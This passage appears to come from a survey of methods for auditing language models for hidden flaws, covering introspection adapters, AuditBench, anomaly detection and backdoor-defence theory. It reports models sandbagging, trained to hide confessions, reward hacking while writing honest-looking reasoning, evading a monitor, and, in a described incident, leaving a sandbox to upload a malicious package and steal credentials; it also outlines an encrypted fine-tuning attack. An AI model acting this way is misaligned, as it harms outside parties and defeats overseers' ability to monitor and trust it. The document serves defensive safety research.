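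In the first experiment, each fine-tuned model had a topic that it brought up only after a trigger. For example, one model referred to American basketball only if the message began with a code starting with 432. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such models, each with its own topic, and kept 100 for testing. A language model scored the reports on a five-point scale. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76 without seeing the trigger. Asking the fine-tuned model directly scored 1.21, and having another language model guess from the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The guesser did about as well as the adapter only when it was given the trigger. The adapter also scored at least 4.58 on models whose trigger was an invisible character, a type that was not in its training data.

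The second experiment used 8,860 models, each fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline. An adapter trained to recover the headline averaged 4.22 on Qwen3-4B.

But neither adapter worked on the other's models. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models. The news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, about what those models scored when asked directly. Each adapter had learned to answer one question about one kind of change. Goel and colleagues attribute this to small, uniform training sets and think more varied ones might help.

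Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the trigger instead of the topic. These failed on all 100 test models for each of five base models. The trigger was three random digits, which a guess would get right about once in 1,000 attempts, so the adapters did no better than chance. The researchers compare the problem to a program that outputs "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it can output "yes", but working out which input produces that output may be practically impossible. They say this explanation is partly speculation.

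### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method by using larger models, planting a much wider range of behaviours, and adding a second training stage to discourage invented reports. They consider the larger models the most important of these changes. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and their planted behaviours fall into eight categories.

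| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only if given a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured malign behaviour | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, in some models alongside harmless quirks |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
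| Heuristic following | 98 | Always recommends the cheapest house |
| Harmful roleplay | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign roleplay | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |

To plant most of these behaviours, the researchers told the original model to behave in the chosen way, kept the responses that complied, and fine-tuned a copy on them. They also tried to remove cues that would let an adapter guess the behaviour. For the heuristics, they rewrote responses that stated the rule openly. For the backdoors, they included examples that paired a wrong trigger with a normal response.

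The first stage of training uses the same loss as Goel and colleagues, but with many questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics. An adapter trained only in this way often describes behaviours that the model doesn't have. The second stage therefore uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Shenoy and colleagues held back 10% of the planted behaviours from the first stage. They let the adapter describe these models, and had a language model score each description from 1 to 10. The better report in a pair, $y^+$, had to score at least 7, and the worse one, $y^-$, at least two points less. Other pairs matched the true description with one of an unrelated behaviour. In its standard form, the loss for one pair is

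$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_A(y^+)}{P_{A_0}(y^+)} - \log\frac{P_A(y^-)}{P_{A_0}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $A_0$ is the adapter as it was after the first stage, $\beta$ is a constant that developers set, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the two adapters are identical, so the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the accurate report and halves the probability of the false one, the loss falls to about 0.22. This stage made reports more accurate on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

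### Model size, variety and latent knowledge

With an adapter, larger models describe themselves much better than smaller ones. On new behaviours from the categories the adapter was trained on, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. The grading was fairly lenient. For example, if a model wrote overly long answers, a report that it had "issues with response length" counted as correct.

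More varied training also helped. With the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters trained on one category described 20.5% of new behaviours from the training categories, and an adapter trained on seven described 64.4%. On AuditBench, a benchmark of models with quite different hidden behaviours, accuracy rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. The number of examples per category mattered less. A Llama adapter trained on 40% of the planted behaviours did as well on AuditBench as one trained on all of them.

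Some kinds of variety in the training set made the results worse. Adding the benign roleplay models reduced correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that 100 examples of harmless helpfulness biased the adapter against reporting harmful behaviour. A developer choosing a training set for a real audit would have no obvious way to know which categories to leave out.

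The adapter can be small. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer of the 14-billion-parameter model was 68.9% as accurate as a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations in one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common as with no adapter. That list is the same for every fine-tuned model, so it can't contain the answer for any of them. It must make the model more likely or better able to express information already in its own weights and activations. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that introspection adapters bring out an existing ability instead of teaching a new one. Single-layer adapters worked best in the early-to-middle layers, which fits this conclusion because the later layers can then turn the information into words.

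### Behaviours already in the base model

In all these tests, the behaviour was new to the model that the adapter had trained on. A concerning circuit that formed during a developer's own training would already be in the base model, and so in every fine-tuned copy of it. Shenoy and colleagues imitated this by starting from two models that already had a hidden flaw. One gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. The other responded to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers and presenting the code as a complete solution. They made fine-tuned copies of each model, planted further behaviours in the copies, and trained an adapter to report only the added behaviours.

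The adapter reported the flaw in 22% and 26% of responses for the two behaviours when the flaw was introduced after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the flaw was there from the start. Without an adapter, neither model ever reported its flaw, even under adversarial questioning.

The rates stayed above zero, which is a little surprising because every training example came from a model with the flaw and none of the correct answers mentioned it. Training had therefore pushed the adapter to leave the flaw out. Bersia and Gaintseva found a similar but stronger effect in activation oracles trained on the suspect model. These adapters had trained on only two categories and hadn't gone through the preference stage, so the rates might fall less with a better one. But the test covers only two behaviours, both planted by researchers.

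The surviving reports would also be hard to pick out. Shenoy and colleagues state that introspection adapters have a high false-positive rate, especially on the base model. When a model has none of the behaviours from the training set, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway. An auditor would see a true report in perhaps one response out of ten, among confident descriptions of things the model doesn't do.

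### AuditBench

A tool that sometimes produces accurate descriptions can still be of little use to an auditor, who doesn't know which ones are accurate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures whether a tool leads to the right conclusion. It covers 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, opposition to AI regulation, and excessive deference to users. The researchers planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of 56 models.

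The four versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. The researchers planted the behaviour by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then tried to extract confessions and, when the model confessed, rewrote its answer to remove the admission. They trained some models only on these rewritten answers and others with a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions and was more effective.

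In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9% of test prompts before the second stage, although nobody had described the behaviour to them. Models trained on documents confessed on about 51%. After KTO training, the rates fell to about 1% and 2%.

The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always talk to the suspect model, and Sheshadri and colleagues give it one further tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeds if a language model judges any of them correct. They ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, or 896 times per tool.

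The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best black-box tool, meaning one that uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The next two tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The most successful tools used another language model to write many varied prompts at once. In one of these tools, the model under investigation writes the user's side of a conversation. The model that favoured Anthropic researchers wrote messages from people who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 or 16 of 16 runs. The method works because fine-tuning had trained the model to predict such users. A circuit that formed during ordinary training might not leave such a clue.

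White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, were less useful overall, and activation oracles were the best of them. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, activation oracles beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. For opposition to AI regulation, the success rate rose from 0% to 88%. The gains were smaller on models that had learned from demonstrations or had gone through KTO training. On models with both kinds of training, extra tools often made the agent perform worse.

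Sheshadri and colleagues found several reasons why good evidence didn't always help. Agents used some tools only five to ten times before going back to ordinary questions. They also followed false leads, such as when a tool that pushed a model's activations towards honesty made the model confess to things it didn't do. Sometimes they had the right clue but didn't form the right hypothesis. For the model that hard-coded test answers, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

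Shenoy and colleagues report that, on the same 56 models and with the benchmark's standard agent, the introspection adapter led to success in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The size of the lead is less certain, because the best result in *AuditBench* is 58.0%, not 53%. Neither paper identifies the run behind the 53%. The benchmark's figures also changed between versions, and the post from March 2026 gives about 37% for conversation alone and over 50% for the two best tools. If 58.0% is the right comparison, the adapter leads by only one point, which could easily be chance even with 896 runs per tool. It is probably fair to call the adapter about as good as the best black-box tool, and clearly better than the other tools that use a model's internals.

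The adapter also produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. That is encouraging because the researchers had trained all 56 not to confess. But they had trained the models to resist questions from an ordinary user, not an adapter. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, so their models may be easier to audit than ones whose flaws emerged more diffusely.

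### Ciphers, a hidden goal and sandbagging

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on three kinds of model that other researchers had designed to be hard to catch. The first kind came from an attack on companies that let customers fine-tune their models. The attacker teaches a model a cipher using harmless text, then trains it on harmful requests and answers, both encrypted, so a reviewer who read the training data might see nothing wrong. The resulting model refuses harmful requests in plain English but complies with encrypted ones.

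The researchers built nine such models with different ciphers, collected the adapter's reports, and had a language model condense them into five predictions. On average, one of the predictions was right in 57.8% of attempts, and the method detected seven of the nine models at least once. The reports said the model would comply with harmful requests but never mentioned a cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in the users' messages, which the model hadn't learned to write.

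The second test used an open copy of the reward-model organism that natural language autoencoders had helped to audit. Across 100 general questions, the adapter reported 16 of the 52 reward-model biases, compared with two for the model alone. The model had never been trained to act on one of the 16 and had picked it up by generalising. But the adapter never reported the goal that connected the biases, which was to get high scores from reward models. It had been trained to report one behaviour per model, so it may never have needed to look for a common cause. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found the common cause, although on a different base model and in a different kind of test.

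The third test was on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute ran an auditing game in which a red team trained models to sandbag and a blue team tried to identify them. The blue team's ten methods included prompting the models, probing their activations, and further training to bring out hidden abilities. According to Shenoy and colleagues, none worked reliably. They tested their adapter on two of the sandbagging models, one that underperformed generally and one that did so only on hacking challenges. The red team had also given the second model quirks to distract auditors.

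The adapter's reports didn't match either model's real behaviour well. They tended to copy the format of the adapter's training examples, claiming for example that the model would answer questions about current events wrongly unless it received a password. The researchers therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of responses from the two sandbagging models and 15.8% of responses from similar AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

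This is some evidence of detection, in a case where other methods had found nothing. But the researchers had trained the adapter on 28 sandbagging models, and they chose this version because including those models improved the result. Shenoy and colleagues note that the game's models might also resemble those 28 in some way unrelated to sandbagging, such as how they were trained or how they phrase answers. They also note that they had few models to compare with and no harmless fine-tuned version of Llama 70B as a control. The two groups' rates differ, but that doesn't establish that the adapter detected sandbagging.

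### Side effects that nobody planted

Researchers had deliberately trained all of these behaviours into the models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked instead at side effects of fine-tuning. They downloaded 213 public adapters that people had made for their own purposes, applied each to the model it was made for, and compared the result with the original model on 1,523 safety prompts. A language model scored how far each answer complied with a harmful request. From these scores, they measured how much each fine-tuned model had changed in each of 13 categories, such as fraud or malware. They then trained introspection adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither.

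They also redesigned the adapter. In one layer, let $W_0x$ be the output of the original weights for an input $x$, and let $\Delta h$ be what the fine-tuning adds. A standard introspection adapter computes its own contribution from $x$ and adds it to the rest:

$$h = W_0x + \Delta h + B A x$$

It never receives $\Delta h$ separately, although that is what it has to describe. The new version takes the original output and the change as two inputs, each normalised by a function $N$:

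$$h = W_0x + B\,\big[A_1 N(W_0x)\,;\,A_2 N(\Delta h)\big]$$

The hardest test used both unfamiliar models and unfamiliar categories. On Qwen3-14B, the new adapter gave the right direction 56.3% of the time, compared with 48.4% for always giving the most common answer from the training set. On a Gemma model, the adapter scored 51.9% and that constant answer 51.0%. These gains are small, though accuracy slightly understates the adapter's advantage because a constant answer can never tell a riskier model from a safer one. Without introspection training, Qwen scored 22.3% and Gemma 31.8%, both worse than random guessing.

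Simple classifiers trained on the same models' activations were competitive with the new adapter. Averaged over several measures, the adapter scored 41.3 on the hardest test and the classifiers 36.8, but the classifiers did better when the models were familiar and only the categories were new. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these results alone don't show a clear practical advantage for self-reports. Unlike a classifier, an adapter can also write a paragraph about what changed, and the new design did this better than the standard one in every test.

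So a model can report unplanned changes, but much less reliably than planted ones. The new design also needs $\Delta h$, which is available only if someone has kept the model from before the change. For a circuit that formed during a model's original training, that branch would have no input.

### The behaviour or the circuit behind it

Every correct answer in these training sets describes a model's behaviour, and none describes the components that produce it. If two models behaved identically because of different circuits, they would have the same label, and training would push the adapter to describe them in the same way. A self-report is therefore at most evidence that some circuit for the behaviour exists, and doesn't show where the circuit is or how it works.

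Self-reports seem to track the behaviour of the model that gives them. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained language models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. A model's explanations often matched its own current behaviour better than that of the model it was explaining. This happened only while the explanations in the training data stayed close enough to its own behaviour. The result is evidence against the idea that such training teaches only plausible imitation, but it concerns behaviour, not mechanisms.

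Activation patching gives some idea of where a report forms. Yoshida and colleagues paired fine-tuned models that had become safer with ones that had become riskier, and asked both models in each pair the same question. They started the answer with the words "I became slightly", then replaced activations in one model with those from the other. The verdict shifted most when they replaced the outputs of the original weights in the late neuron blocks, just before the model wrote "safer" or "riskier". Those weights are the same in both models, so their outputs could differ only because of changes elsewhere in the network. The experiment shows where the verdict forms, which may be far from whatever made the model less safe.

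The failure to report triggers may have a related explanation. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a rank-1 change, $b\,a^{\top}$, to a weight matrix $W$, with $a$ responding to the trigger and $b$ producing the behaviour. On a question without the trigger, the incoming activation $x$ might have no component along $a$, so the change would do nothing and an outside detector would see nothing. But an introspection adapter can alter the activation, say by adding $s$. The difference between the changed and unchanged models is then

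$$(W + b\,a^{\top})(x+s) - W(x+s) = (a \cdot s)\,b$$

If $s$ has a component along $a$, the hidden behaviour becomes partly active and the model can describe $b$. The trigger direction $a$ affects the model only through the single number $a \cdot s$, which is too little to reconstruct $a$.

This picture is simplified, and nobody has shown that adapters work this way, but Goel and colleagues similarly suggested that a model may only need to set off some version of a hidden behaviour to report it. This picture would also explain how an adapter could report a circuit that is inactive on every input an auditor tries, which no detector that only reads activations can do. A less interesting possibility is that the planted behaviours leak slightly into ordinary answers and the adapter amplifies the leak. Some leakage did occur. When the trigger was an invisible character at a random position, a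 guesser with 20 ordinary questions scored 2.31 out of 5.

If a circuit responds to signs of testing, a report might reveal that the model sometimes hides its abilities, but not what triggers this. Developers could still take that as a reason to search for the trigger by other means. But an adapter would reveal little about a circuit whose effect on behaviour nobody has described, because it is trained only on behaviours that somebody could describe.

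## The shortage of true examples, and detection without them

Nearly every detector described so far was trained and tested on flaws that researchers had planted. Matthew Barnett's 2019 proposal for a trained checker raised the question of what data such a checker would train on. Planting flaws is the practical answer, but it is a good one only if planted flaws resemble those that training might produce by itself. There are reasons to doubt that they do, and some methods try to detect danger without any examples of it.

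### Backdoors as stand-ins for betrayal

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a backdoor is a good stand-in for deceptive alignment. He thinks Hubinger's three conditions are useful for preventing deceptive alignment but matter much less to an engineer who needs to find out what is wrong with a finished model. For that engineer, a deceptive model is one that will act against its developers because of a trigger that is hard to find during development and, probably, substantial internal circuitry. A backdoored network fits this description, and there is already a large literature on detecting, reconstructing and removing backdoors.

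Casper thought the circuitry might even give developers an advantage. A model could wait for an event that nobody can stage, such as the factoring of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a code-breaking challenge. Developers couldn't put the factors in a test, but they might be able to alter the model's activations so it behaves as if it had seen them.

He also pointed out a weakness in the comparison. People usually plant backdoors crudely, by pasting a pattern into some of the training images. When Emily Wenger and colleagues instead relabelled images that already contained an ordinary object, so that the object became the trigger, several detection methods failed. Casper and his colleagues found that some tools could still sometimes catch these backdoors. But if planting a flaw in a slightly more natural way makes it harder to detect, flaws that nobody planted may be harder to detect too.

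Commenting on Casper's argument, Charlie Steiner argued that a backdoored network usually misbehaves as soon as the trigger appears, whereas a deceptive AI might act on its knowledge of the world more gradually. For example, it might take slightly more access than it needs on each of a thousand tasks. Casper agreed strongly and added the point to his post. If Steiner is right, there may be no single moment when the model switches from good behaviour to bad, and so no clear way to label its activations as before or after the switch. Steiner also noted that people who search for backdoors often know what they are looking for, such as an input that makes the network put every image in one class, but nobody has an equally exact description of deception.

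### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The side effects of planting a flaw show up in activations as well as weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations:

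$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ texts and $j$ is the position. They then translated $\bar{\delta}_j$ into the tokens most associated with it, and added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered unrelated requests. One model had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers. When they added the difference while asking this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a "cozy cat coffee".

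The researchers tested 33 models with planted properties, including false beliefs, secret words and emergent misalignment. An agent based on GPT-5 read the results from the activation differences, could send each model five prompts, and had to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. It identified the general purpose for 91% of the models, and for 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent that could only talk to the models identified the purpose for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

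This detection method is impressive, but the result is worrying for the evidence behind other detectors, because the trace appeared even on web texts unrelated to the planted property. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a network can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's value in three fine-tuned models. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

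Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. For models with false beliefs, adding even a tenth as much ordinary text reduced it considerably, and with equal amounts, the agent's average score never rose above 2 out of 5. The models also absorbed the false beliefs less well, especially a small Llama model, so part of the reduction may come from weaker false beliefs. But training a model broadly to hold conversations left little or no trace, which suggests that strong traces come from narrow training.

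A concerning circuit that formed during a developer's main training run would form among highly varied data, so the network would have no single topic to represent constantly. Other researchers have tested activation oracles on the same kind of secret-word models as some of those in this study, and most other planted flaws come from similarly narrow fine-tuning. High scores on such models may therefore partly measure how well a detector recognises narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as the planted property can survive, which seems like an easy way to improve most experiments in this field.

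### What would count as a true example

Instead of planting, researchers could collect cases in which ordinary models seem to deceive someone. Smith and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough, because labelling a case as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believed and was trying to achieve.

In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. The summaries would be the same whether the model had worked out how to evade the monitor or had just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities.

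Researchers have to vary the model's circumstances to tell such a reflex from a bluff, and they have to do this for each behaviour they want to label. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. If the dog keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a reflex.

Another difficulty is that models play along with fiction. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who has to answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the President that everything was secure, and described its own rigid posture and unwavering eyes as it did so. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the writer of such prompts most likely had, it very often answered AI safety researcher. The benchmark would count the reply to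 the President as dishonest, but a detector could reasonably classify it as fiction and not flag it.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to admit that it was Gemini. After most MASK prompts, by contrast, it called itself Gemini again once they told it to stop roleplaying. They think the Qwen prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false answer was an honest mistake.

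Model organisms don't avoid these problems. Ordinary fine-tuning may instil only a reflex. Training on invented documents can implant a belief, but sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible. Researchers usually check for the belief by asking the model about it, but its answers can't confirm the belief once they have trained it to lie about it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs with other visible effects. For example, a model trained to think that the user is a woman may write differently even if it refuses to say why.

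Labels are clearer when a model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive. But a detector trained on those cases might recognise only the written plan, and any deception without one would be labelled as honest in the training set.

Smith and colleagues argue that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but that nobody could currently demonstrate it. This is a harder problem than a small training set, because collecting more transcripts of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

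### Misalignment from reward hacking

Some flaws are partly planted and partly spontaneous. One example comes from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by a method the developers didn't intend, such as making a program exit with a success code before its tests run. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's real training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. The researchers had told the models about the hacks, either in the prompt or by training them on invented documents, but hadn't trained them on the wider misbehaviour.

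Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open ones. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained four models on difficult programming problems that they had made hackable. All four learned to use the hacks in most versions of the training when the prompt described the hacks and included an instruction not to use them. Two of the four learned to use them when the information about the hacks came only from documents.

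The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In the most striking case, a small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of runs of one test, but its rate of misaligned behaviour on three other tests was between 2.5% and 5.5%. A comparison model that went through the same training with the hacks disabled also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which makes the effect of the hacking itself less certain. In two larger models, the invented documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, which the Anthropic researchers hadn't found in theirs.

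One unexpected result comes closer to concealment. In some runs, Golechha and colleagues penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. It still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning often described an honest attempt at the problem. These runs showed less misalignment elsewhere. The researchers suspect that a cheat the model doesn't reason about may be closer to something memorised. If so, Smith and colleagues would probably class it as a reflex, but the written reasoning would still mislead a reader.

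### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious unplanned cases on record involve real harm. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5, which went furthest, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into a real security company's database.

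Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

The investigators also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it acted outside its sandbox about as often as before. When they added an explicit statement that the host was on the live public internet, the model no longer uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

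Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between models, and no goal beyond finishing the exercise.

The incidents partly fit the hidden-circuit picture. Nobody asked for this behaviour, testing before release didn't reveal it, and it appeared in an unusual situation, with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no solution within the permitted targets. But a model with a hidden goal shouldn't need momentum, and Mythos 5 seemed to. A reminder to stay within the task's scope made it stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. That looks more like a general tendency to carry on with a task than a separate part that activates under particular conditions.

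Investigators still don't know what the model believed, even though they had its full transcript, its activations and as many replays as they wanted. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these, natural language autoencoders produced explanations in which the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, because these explanations often contain invented details. The model may have been lying, fooling itself or mistaken. Anyone who wanted to use the transcript to train a deception detector would have to label it without knowing which of these was true. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, missed the incident because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true.

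Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause. Biased reasoning did occur in its training runs, but it didn't become more common as they went on. Reward hacking is still a plausible contributor. Anthropic has also trained an Opus-sized model on 80 real training environments that the company knew were hackable. In simulated versions of such incidents, this model stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, while the version from before this training never did. In tests with no obvious grader, it appeared aligned. This model may be the closest thing yet to a natural example for a detector, because although developers chose the environments, ordinary training produced the misbehaviour, which was both conditional and broad. However, the model's goal of getting a high score was explicit in its written reasoning, so it is still not an example of a concealed flaw.

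### Rare flaws and false alarms

Even a detector that worked equally well on natural flaws would have trouble if they were rare. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 contains a concerning circuit, and a detector catches 95% of these models but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have the circuit, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 models without the circuit. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

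It is easier to see what a detector would need if we use odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{alarm})}{P(\text{no flaw} \mid \text{alarm})} = \frac{P(\text{flaw})}{P(\text{no flaw})} \times \frac{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{flaw})}{P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no flaw})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence from an alarm is. For this detector it is 0.95/0.05, or 19. If developers think there is a 1% chance that their model has a concerning circuit, the odds are 1 to 99 before the test, so an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to make the flaw as likely as not. To reach that ratio, a detector that catches 95% of flaws would have to raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean models. Introspection adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have, so they probably fall far short of this.

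Showing that a detector meets that standard would also be hard. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, researchers would need to run it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm. They could do this with small adapters, but no developer has 300 independently trained frontier models.

The rate at which the detector catches real flaws is harder still to measure, because measuring it requires real flaws. If the detector catches 95% of planted flaws but only 20% of spontaneous ones, its likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 4 for the spontaneous ones. A clean result also becomes almost worthless. At a prior of 1%, a clean result would lower the probability of a flaw to about 0.05% if the detector caught 95% of flaws, but only to about 0.84% if it caught 20%. Developers who had tested the detector only on planted flaws wouldn't know which probability to use.

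Nobody knows whether the right prior is 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 or practically zero, and these numbers only illustrate how much an alarm's reliability depends on it. An alarm that is right 2% of the time could still justify examining a model more closely, if that examination is a better test than the detector.

### Learning what is normal

Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to detect danger without examples of it. Researchers record a network's internal activity on inputs where they trust its behaviour, model the normal patterns, and flag any later input that produces different ones. They don't have to define deception or guess the trigger. In principle, the method could catch a model that gives an acceptable answer for an unusual reason.

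A simple way to measure "different" is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations on the new input, $\mu$ is their average on the trusted inputs, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary on those inputs and how they vary together. Suppose that two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 10. If only the first is 4 above its average, the distance is 4. If instead only the second is 4 above its average, the distance is 0.4, because that activation often varies by that much.

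Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many versions of the idea. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly if the prompt included a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut if it included a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from Alice's group. They then had to pick out the questions with names from Bob's group in a harder set, where all the names were new to them.

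The Mahalanobis distance on activations gave an average AUC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. Results varied widely, and no detector worked for every model and task. On arithmetic, the detectors typically did very well, and many were perfect in at least one layer. On questions about city populations, the average across detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing, even though Llama had learned to answer those questions in two different ways. On judging whether a text was positive or negative, detectors for both models were close to chance on average.

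An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, and the detectors usually did better on it, apparently because they could recognise the name instead of the shortcut. In the new test, the detectors did about as well when the shortcut happened to give the right answer as when it didn't. They were therefore responding to something other than wrong answers, as they are meant to, but it might have been the type of name rather than the shortcut.

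Combining two detectors that each have a likelihood ratio of 19 would give a ratio of 361 if their mistakes were independent. But Johnston and colleagues found that different detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.97 in one comparison. Detectors that instead measured how much each attention head affected the answer were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply adding these measurements to the activations didn't improve performance.

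The method also depends on the quality of its trusted data, because any circuit already active on the trusted inputs is treated as normal. If a deceptively aligned model reasoned about its training on every training example, the detector could flag that reasoning only when it led to something new. Harmless changes in the inputs can cause problems too, because real use contains many of them and each could set off false alarms. In one set of science questions, the answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The detectors' average AUC for Mistral on that set was 0.52, possibly because this accidental change hid the difference they were meant to find.

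### When defence is provably possible

The experiments leave open whether a better method could always succeed. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this question mathematically, as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and all belong to a known class $\mathcal{F}$.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
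2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$, which must satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ and an ordinary random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger, and has to say which.

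The defender can inspect the function it receives and try it on additional random inputs. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

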